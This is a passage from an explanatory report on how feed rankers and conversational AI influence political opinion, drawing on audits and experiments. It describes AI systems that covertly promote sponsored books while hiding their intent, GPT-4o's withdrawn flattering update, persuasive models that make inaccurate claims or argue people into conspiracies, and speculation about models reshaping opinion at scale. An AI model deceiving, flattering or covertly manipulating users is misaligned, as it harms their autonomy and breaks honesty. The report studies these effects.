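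An effect of this size would be easy to miss in other studies. It is smaller than the 0.69-point limit in the advertising experiment, which had far fewer participants. It is also an effect on behaviour. The message reminded people to do something many already approved of and did not try to change whom they supported.

Facebook showed the message to almost everyone, whatever their politics. In 2014 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned that a company could show such a message only to people likely to vote for the candidate it preferred, and that perhaps nobody outside the company would notice. He did not accuse Facebook of having done this.

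### X and its owner's posts

Elon Musk owns X, posts on it frequently, and gave more than $100 million to a group supporting Donald Trump in 2024. Critics suspect he has also used X's ranker to promote himself and his politics.

Musk's posts were unusually prominent soon after he bought Twitter. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, using 188 left-leaning participants and 188 similar right-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The next most widely shown account in the ranked feeds, the US president's, appeared in 68.

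The ranked feed also gave right-leaning accounts more visibility and left-leaning accounts less, whichever party the participant supported. But this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether an account posted agitating content, whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it, and whether it was verified. Right-leaning accounts seem to have gained visibility because they were more provocative and closer to Musk, though the study can't prove what caused the pattern.

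Participants followed Musk more than any other account, so an engagement ranker would have shown his posts widely even without special treatment. That same month, the newsletter Platformer, citing people inside the company, reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000 after one of his posts got fewer views than one by President Biden. The feed data are consistent with that report, but also with a smaller boost or none.

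The main evidence of a deliberate change in 2024 is an abrupt rise in views, reposts and likes of Musk's posts shortly after he endorsed Trump on July 13. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, measured the rise against other prominent political accounts. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* says their analysis also suggested a boost for some Republican-leaning accounts, and describes the findings as preliminary. Musk made the endorsement just after a gunman shot at Trump, so interest in his posts would have risen anyway. The researchers say X's growing opacity makes it hard to be certain whether anyone altered the ranker.

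A smaller test has the same problem. The New York Times created six new accounts on X that autumn, and the platform recommended that each follow Musk, SpaceX and Tesla, according to Calcalist. Platforms often suggest their most popular accounts to newcomers, and Musk's is one of the most popular.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) tested X's feed with 1,120 automated accounts in the weeks after the 2024 election. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities, built from census data and a survey of political types, and a language model chose what that person would like, follow or ignore. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranker amplified right-leaning posts by about 22% for left-leaning accounts and 25% for right-leaning ones. It also reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning accounts.

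An engagement ranker might show left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts without the owner's intervention, because people reply to posts that offend them. Twitter's tilt to the right also predates Musk's ownership. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of the 2022 midterm elections, provides another baseline. It found that the ranked feed changed the partisan balance of what people saw, but only slightly compared with the effect of whom they followed.

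The audits show that X's ranked feed has favoured right-leaning posts and that posts by its owner, Elon Musk, have been unusually prominent. The claim that Musk ordered changes to help Trump remains an allegation. Intent matters less for users than for regulators, since X's ranker moved some opinions to the right in Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment whether or not anyone meant it to.

### Who controls TikTok's ranker

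In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to give up control of the app's American business or see the app banned. One of the law's main justifications was that China's government could make ByteDance alter the ranker to influence Americans. When TikTok challenged the law in court, the US government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but argued that the ability to do so was dangerous enough to justify the law.

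China approved a deal over TikTok in December 2025, and a new American venture took over the following month. Techdirt, a technology blog, reported in July 2026 that ByteDance still owned 19.9% and that users had kept the same app. The blog is openly hostile to the deal and says the deal gave control to friends of President Trump. It argued in *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) that the deal made the original worries about TikTok worse.

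Suspicion has shifted from China's government to the American president's allies, but both arguments concern who could alter the ranker, and neither establishes that anyone did. Researchers could test whether the change of owner changed the feed by comparing what identical automated accounts were shown before and after January 2026, but only if someone collected the earlier data.

### Why owners can act faster and less visibly

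Showing 100 million people one extra post a day for 30 days takes 3 billion views, which would cost a campaign about $75 million at the price political advertisers paid Facebook in 2020. The posts would carry an ad label, and Meta's public ad library would list them with a cost range. A deceptive network avoids the label, but it needs posts that real people will reshare, and it loses its accounts if the platform catches it. A platform's owner can raise the scores of the same posts in every feed at once, at no charge and with no label.

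Platforms do change feeds this quickly, as Meta did with its emergency measures around the 2020 election. Allcott and colleagues had planned to keep political ads out of participants' feeds into December 2020, but Meta unexpectedly stopped political ads for all users once voting ended, which cut the experiment short. Meta made these changes openly or for defensible reasons, but a company with worse motives would have the same tools.

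Owners face some limits. They need engineers to change the feed, and those engineers may talk to reporters, as Twitter's apparently did in 2023. Users may also leave if their feeds fill with posts they dislike.

### What audits and disclosure rules can detect

Outside auditors can see what a ranker shows but not how it works. They compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, accounts with different politics, or one month with the next. These methods can detect a large and lasting tilt but rarely identify its cause, because a ranker that learns from engagement can produce the same pattern as a deliberate boost. Audits also tend to be slow. Morosini and colleagues collected their data in November 2024 and released their results in July 2026, too late for voters to use them.

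Published code gives outsiders limited help in detecting whether someone has deliberately tilted a feed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) says that the 2023 release made X's ranking system publicly auditable, but that release was incomplete, and outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. Complete code would show a rule that favoured one named account. However, someone could also tilt X's current ranker by changing the data it learns from, which would leave the published rules unchanged.

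The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators more access and applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the main factors in their ranking and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, which auditors can compare with the ranked feed. They must also keep a public library of ads, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to internal data. Each year, they must assess how their service could harm elections and public debate, among other risks. The European Commission can demand documents and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

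X's internal records from July 2024, such as a log of ranking changes or the results of tests it ran at the time, could show whether someone had changed the treatment of Musk's account. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

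The European Commission's recent findings about rankers concern health and compulsive use more than politics. In July 2026 it objected to Facebook's and Instagram's personalized recommendations as part of an addictive design, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). In November 2026 it objected to TikTok's "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It had also opened an investigation in December 2024 into how TikTok had handled the risks to Romania's presidential vote.

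Political bias is harder to police than either of those harms, because people disagree about what an unbiased feed would contain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the law's risk rules should have helped prevent X's Grok chatbot from producing sexualized images of children. She asks what we should expect for more contested content if regulators can't enforce the rules when almost everyone agrees about the harm.

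Yearly risk reports and audits are also better at detecting a lasting bias than a brief one. An owner could boost a candidate's posts for the last week of a campaign and then restore the old settings. Regulators would find out only afterwards, and only if the company had kept a record of the change.

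## From choosing posts to writing messages

Advertisers, deceptive networks and platform owners need someone to make the posts they want to spread. A language model can write the message and, in a conversation, answer the recipient's objections.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much persuasive writing adds to favorable placement. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to keep from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books to promote, so a blind pick would be a promoted book about 20% of the time. On an ordinary search page that moved promoted books up the results, 22.4% of participants chose one, which is close enough to 20% to be chance. With a chatbot that listed promoted books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told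 the chatbot to persuade people to choose the promoted books, 61.2% did.

The two chatbots had the same layout, so the 34-point difference comes from what the model wrote. Only 22% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Book choices should be easier to change than political opinions, however, because participants cared little about which book they chose. Only about a third kept the book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead.

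### Rankers and conversational models compared

| | Engagement ranker | Conversational model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Clicks, replies, viewing time | Whatever its developer trains it for or its instructions say, including a change of opinion |
| Control of content | Picks from posts that people have made | Writes every word |
| Control of attention | Fills a feed that people already open many times a day | Needs someone to start a conversation and continue it |
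| Personal tailoring | Uses a long record of what each person did | Uses what the person says in the conversation, plus any profile it receives |
| Learning from the response | Learns from every view | Adapts within a conversation, but improves between conversations only if developers retrain it |

The ranker gets more of people's attention and has more data about them, but the conversational model can write its own messages and be given a specific objective. Anyone who can write an instruction can tell a chatbot to argue for higher taxes, and it will usually try to do so in every reply, whereas an engagement ranker has no equivalent setting.

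### Changing opinions by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, and they moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed by 26.5.

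In a *Nature* paper published the same day, Lin, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues measured how chatbots affect support for candidates. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary by the Washington think tank AEI, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of campaign ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in repeat experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

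The American shift is less than half the average shift in the policy experiments, probably because people had made up their minds about Trump long before. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern on X, where opinions on specific topics changed but party loyalty didn't.

### What made the models persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of increasing a model's effect in the 2025 experiments.

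| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a model that predicts persuasion: open models | 2.3 |
| The same: commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
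| Using personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The model that picks replies is in effect a ranker. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each step, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, this model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. A feed chooses posts the same way, except that its value model scores each post by adding up predicted clicks and replies.

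This is therefore a direct test of a ranker designed to persuade. The ranker raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of the far larger GPT-4o. It added little to commercial models, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter. The researchers think a ranker would do better with more varied replies to choose from.

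#### More claims, less accuracy

Most of the changes that worked also led the models to make more factual claims. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model to use evidence worked better than telling it to use storytelling, moral appeals or sympathetic listening.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking replies for persuasion also lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

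The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of solid ones. Telling a model to be truthful may not prevent this. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai say that the models in the *Nature* experiments spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

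#### Personalization

Personalization added only 0.4 points in these experiments, and no personalization method added more than one, although people often worry that AI will find the right argument for each person. The methods included giving the model each participant's starting opinion and reasons, and training it on data that included age, gender and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

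These results don't rule out larger gains from better data. A platform has years of records of what a person has watched and clicked on, far more than a short survey can collect. The comparison group also got some tailoring, since any chatbot responds to what the person has just written. That may be part of why conversations beat a fixed message in the British experiments, although a conversation can also include more facts than a 200-word message.

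### Models against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI models and people persuade others, using 18,978 text conversations. Participants didn't know which they were talking to. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the other groups by more, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

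The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved to 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

The models lost their lead when the researchers held them to the debaters' length and speed. A model's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the two were equally persuasive (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much they can say in a few minutes, and there is little sign that they understand how to change minds better than a good debater does.

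The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones.

### Persuading people to act

Stating an opinion in a survey commits a person to nothing, so researchers have also measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

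The approaches that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the model could combine all the techniques. The gains in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Facebook's 2010 turnout message similarly prompted people to do something many already approved of. A campaign could therefore benefit from an AI system that changes no one's opinion, if the system gets more of the campaign's supporters to donate or vote.

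### How long the effects last

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher, both immediately and five weeks later. The table compares this follow-up with two others.

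| Experiment | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | About 7 to 12 points, depending on the version and instructions | 36% to 42% left after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.363 on a five-point scale | 0.206 after five weeks (57% left) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), several models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months (about 14% left) |

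In the 2026 follow-up, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In a separate test, a model had persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group did. When the researchers gave participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier persuasion had no detectable effect on how much they donated.

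If opinions on a 100-point scale have an SD of about 30 points, the immediate effect of 12.9 points is 0.43 SD, more than three times the shift from switching on X's ranker for seven weeks. The 1.9 points that remained later would be about 0.06 SD, half of that shift. But both effects come from one conversation on one issue. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, and a feed provides repeated exposure every day.

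### When people can ignore the chatbot

The conditions in these experiments were much more favourable than those in a feed. Participants earned money for attending, had nothing else on the screen, and gave their opinions straight after the conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A person may look at a post in a feed for only a few seconds, which is too short for 37 factual claims. The next post may also argue the opposite.

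Chen and colleagues tested what happens without a captive audience by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If each of those conversations had a lasting effect of five percentage points, as the researchers assume, the average effect on everyone who saw the ad would be about 0.04 points.

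They estimate that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video ads. This comparison depends on their assumption, which favours the chatbot, that an ad keeps only 1% of its survey effect in real life while a conversation keeps all of it. The 12 experts they surveyed gave a median estimate of 14% for ads. At 14%, ads would cost about $7 per person persuaded, and the chatbot would cost roughly seven to ten times as much.

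Their study used models from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models with campaign videos on some of the same issues and found that the models shifted attitudes more than the videos did. A chatbot is therefore more likely to persuade someone who talks to it, but people are no more likely to start a conversation with it.

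Campaigns are already trying to solve that problem by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026) describes a growing number of midterm campaigns whose chatbots hold thousands of text conversations a day, sometimes to gather opinions and sometimes to change them. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026), a partner at Vector Political, which sells the service, says that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. This means that 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have a conversation of that length. Vendors have reason to quote high numbers, but even these are close to what Chen and colleagues found.

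The number of people a message reaches may therefore matter more than how well it persuades them, as *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) expects AI to reinforce what people already see and do, because most people will keep consuming little political news. Both arguments are weaker for a company whose feed or assistant people already use every day than for a campaign that has to find its own audience.

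#### Warnings and labels

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. Telling people that the AI is trying to persuade them may work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. It tested 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them.

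When Salvi and colleagues told shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled them as sponsored, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a fall of 5.7 points that was not statistically significant. People may be more willing to resist a political argument than a book recommendation.

### Systems that both choose and write

A platform that combined a feed's ability to hold attention with a language model's ability to write would avoid the main weakness of each. Parts of such systems are already in use, but researchers have measured little of their effect on opinions.

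#### Generated feeds

AI-made posts are now prevalent across most social media, and much of this material is designed to catch attention or exploit algorithmic trends, according to Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026). PBS's *AI content supercharges confusion and spreads misleading information, critics warn* cites fake videos of cats diving at the Olympics and rabbits on a trampoline that have each had hundreds of millions of views. In the autumn of 2025, Meta and OpenAI launched feeds made up of AI-generated videos.

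In these feeds, people still decide what to generate, and the ranker picks among the results as it does with any other post. So far, creators can just respond to the ranker faster and more cheaply. The greater fear is of a feed that generates its own videos, tests them on viewers and makes more of whatever holds their attention, without waiting for a creator to notice what works. It would still be optimizing for attention, so its effects on opinion might be as incidental as those of today's rankers. View counts measure reach and can't show whether such a feed changes what anyone believes.

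#### Generated ads

Meta's advertising tools can already generate variations of an ad's text and images, and its delivery system favours the versions that get a response. That response is a click, a purchase or a donation, since a platform can't observe a change of mind without a survey. A campaign that tunes its ads this way would therefore get better at raising money from supporters before it got better at converting opponents. The petition experiments suggest that models are good at the former.

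Companies are also starting to put sponsored content inside chatbots, where the ad and the advice come from the same model. Salvi and colleagues tested a chatbot that promoted books and instructed one version to hide its intent. That version was less effective than the openly persuasive one, but 40.7% of people still chose a promoted book, about twice the rate expected by chance, and only 15% reported noticing any bias. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, but most still kept it.

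#### Assistants that aim to please

General-purpose chatbots have the audience that campaign chatbots lack. About half of American adults use them, and about 42% of those users look up information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Before the November midterms, some chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. An assistant's answers can matter even if nobody told it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies in which ordinary conversations with chatbots shifted people's political views.

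Developers train assistants partly on what people approve of, which can reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in A/B tests. Facebook's 2018 change to its feed had also passed its tests, while users complained that quality was falling.

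An assistant like this would mostly confirm what people already think. Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) reports that researchers warned chatbots were doing this to voters before the midterms, but these warnings are not measurements of the effect. If the researchers are right, the effect would be hard to see in an average, because the assistant would push conservatives and liberals in opposite directions. If an assistant remembered its users for years and its developer kept whichever version brought people back most often, it could also shape their preferences without anyone planning it. The OpenAI episode is evidence that training on approval can produce flattery, but it ended too soon to show whether months of flattery would change anyone's politics.

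## Whether weak effects from feeds predict weak effects from stronger systems

Chatbots have out-argued champion debaters in experiments, while large changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds barely moved political attitudes. Anyone forecasting what more capable systems will do has to decide which of these results to extrapolate from. People who extrapolate from feeds usually reason in five steps:

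1. Social media companies have optimized their feeds heavily, for years.
2. Feeds reach most citizens, many times a day.
3. Changing feeds, or leaving them for weeks, barely moved political attitudes.
4. The obstacle must therefore be people, who resist messages and hear competing ones.
5. A more skilful system would meet the same obstacle, so greater skill will help little.

Most researchers who find the evidence reassuring rely mainly on the fourth step, and much of their evidence for it is not about feeds.

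### The evidence that people are hard to persuade

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues that if listening to other people had mostly done harm, humans would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals lost their sight. Since we still listen, he reasons, we are probably fairly good at judging whom and what to believe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Mercier rejected the idea of an arms race between tricksters and their victims because it assumes that people started out very gullible.

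In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest case that fears about AI and elections are overblown. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news. When people make mistakes, they more often doubt true stories than believe false ones.

Studies of political campaigns also find small effects, which political scientists often call "minimal effects." Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. They estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, and nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero. Aggarwal and colleagues studied a campaign that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout.

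Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in an earlier commentary, *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Plenty of it is already free online, and most people ignore it. Most people consume so much more reliable news than misinformation that, to tip the balance, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it raised the appeal of reliable news. They acknowledged that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies.

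The campaign experiments are better evidence of people's resistance to persuasion than the feed experiments, because the campaigns were trying to persuade people. But the experiments mostly tested one-way messages in contests where most voters could already use party labels to decide whom to support.

### Nobody trained the feeds to persuade

Companies optimized their feeds for engagement, so the null results may only mean that opinions rarely change as a side effect of that optimization. When researchers in the British chatbot experiments of 2025 trained a ranker to predict opinion change, it made a small model noticeably more persuasive.

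Those who find the weak effects reassuring can reply that campaigns do want to change votes and still have little success. During the 2024 presidential election, campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads. Product advertisers have an even clearer target, since they can count sales. Yet a meta-analysis that Simon and Altay cite found that a 1% increase in advertising spending typically raised sales by only about 0.1%.

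This reply repairs much of the argument, but it replaces the evidence from feeds with evidence from ads. Ads are brief and can't answer objections. Many of the political ads on Facebook in 2020 also asked supporters for money, so even these campaigns were often optimizing for something other than changing minds.

### The experiments changed one thing at a time

The premise that feeds barely moved attitudes rests on experiments that left the rest of society unchanged, and Cunningham's multiplier is only a rough attempt to allow for this. The campaign experiments have a similar limit. When two parties both advertise heavily, extra ads for one may have no effect, although either party might lose votes if it stopped advertising.

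Simon and Altay answer that longer exposure doesn't obviously have a larger effect. Eight months of advertising, with 754 ads, hardly affected the voters in Aggarwal's study. People become more likely to believe a claim they hear repeatedly, but this effect disappears when they distrust the source. Pillai, Kim and Fazio found that repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less.

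The Trump result supports the objection as much as the reply. If repetition moves the two parties in opposite directions, it polarizes the country, and an average across both parties would barely show it. The eight-month study is more reassuring, though the ads were one addition to everything else voters saw.

How well small experiments predict the effects of stronger systems depends on how people come to use those systems. The experiments are a fair guide to what the first campaign to run a persuasive chatbot will gain, because its chatbot competes with many other messages. They are a much poorer guide to the effects in a country where most people get their political information from the same two or three assistants.

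### Partisan attitudes are the hardest case

The 2020 experiments mostly measured attitudes like hostility toward the other party, which Americans form over decades. The resistance of such attitudes to change may not carry over to subjects people have hardly considered. Adam Berinsky, an MIT political scientist, compared the results of chatbot experiments in an email to a columnist that Climateer Invest (2026) reposted. The chatbots moved preferences by three or four points between the American presidential candidates, about 10 points in the Canadian and Polish elections, and 14 to 22 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

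The psychedelics effect is about five times as large as the American presidential one, though the comparison is rough because the questions and electorates differed. Other results fit this pattern. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. On X, the ranked feed changed opinions about Zelensky and the Trump investigations but not party loyalty. Simon and Altay themselves acknowledge that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate.

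One reply is that opinions that change easily also change back. Most of the effect of the 2026 conversations had faded when researchers surveyed people again months later. Once parties take sides on a new issue, their supporters also have a cue to follow, though Simon and Altay stress that people still weigh the policy itself. This is reassuring about public opinion in the long run, but less so about a referendum, where an effect has to last only until voting day.

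Another reply is that a large shift on an unfamiliar subject may simply be learning. Someone who knows nothing about psychedelics and hears relevant facts ought to change her mind. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's covert MK Ultra programme. That would fit Mercier's view that people respond to good arguments.

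However, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models can also argue people into false beliefs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the number of claims each type of persuader made accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. They infer that the quantity of claims matters whether or not the claims are true. Mercier's filters probably work best when people have time to check a claim or already know the source, and people have neither advantage when a stranger makes 37 claims in 15 minutes.

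### Influence without a change in average opinion

Even if the first four premises were true, a system could affect politics without changing what the average person believes. It could change which issues people think about, get one side's supporters to vote, or recruit a small, active group. Switching on X's ranker changed people's policy priorities, and Facebook's 2010 message raised turnout, though it was not meant to change anyone's opinion. A thousand new activists could matter a great deal in a local party, even though they would not show up in a national survey.

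AI seems to be good at prompting action. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, the model increased giving to Save the Children more than three times as much as 18 fundraisers did, although their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Those who expect stronger systems to have weak effects too have several replies. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that people who consume fringe material mostly go looking for it, so supplying more of it won't attract many others. Simon and Altay add that politicians and the public influence each other's priorities, which limits how far anyone can impose an agenda. Rival campaigns can also use the same tools to mobilize their own supporters.

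These replies make a sudden wave of AI-recruited extremists seem less likely, but they don't rule out effects on turnout or priorities, which could decide an election even if minds are hard to change. Some researchers who doubt that AI will transform public opinion expect it to do harm in other ways. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts larger effects from cheaper production and monitoring, and from states that build their preferred narratives into AI. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, co-author of *Don't Panic (Yet)*, says he expects a steady loss of trust in institutions.

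### The argument for expecting strong effects

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to very strange outcomes. University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. People who share the worry can now make a fuller argument:

1. AI systems already persuade better than expert humans in text conversation.
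2. Developers can train systems specifically to persuade, which nobody did with feeds.
3. One system can talk with millions of people at once.
4. People increasingly consult these systems by choice and trust the answers.
5. A company, a government or an accident of training could therefore change opinion across a society before anyone organized a response.

The first premise has good support. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were, and none exceeded the estimate for AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the results in the newsletter *Import AI 462* under the heading "Superpersuasion".

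Altman's prediction has therefore come true, but only for single text conversations in which the model can write at full speed. Nobody has yet documented the strange outcomes.

For the third premise, *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that opinions usually spread as people persuade each other, whereas an AI system could persuade millions directly and so change mass opinion quickly. It adds that recommender systems already personalize what people see and could do so to persuade each user. Personalization has been the weakest part of this case so far, since it added almost nothing in the British experiments.

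Hackenburg and colleagues describe how a system's supplier could gain power even if everyone had equal access to the system. The supplier decides which positions the model will argue for, much as a platform's owner decides how its feed ranks posts. Campaigns on both sides of a referendum might use the same model and find that it argues more readily for one of them.

Altman later worried, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), about models that "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from them, it might subtly convince them of something without anybody intending it. This resembles the preference shaping that researchers have simulated with recommenders. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped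 Cowen was right.

Altman's company benefits when people believe its models are powerful, and Simon and Altay list self-serving industry claims among the reasons for exaggerated fears. That is a reason to discount his forecasts but not the experiments, because academics and a British government institute ran them.

### How AI companies' safety frameworks treat persuasion

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion.

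OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. It also left persuasion off a second list of risks that need more research. It still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and investigates influence operations.

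OpenAI's decision isn't evidence that persuasion by AI is weak, because a chatbot that swung a national election without killing anyone would probably not meet the definition of severe harm. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now handle persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or through its existing policies.

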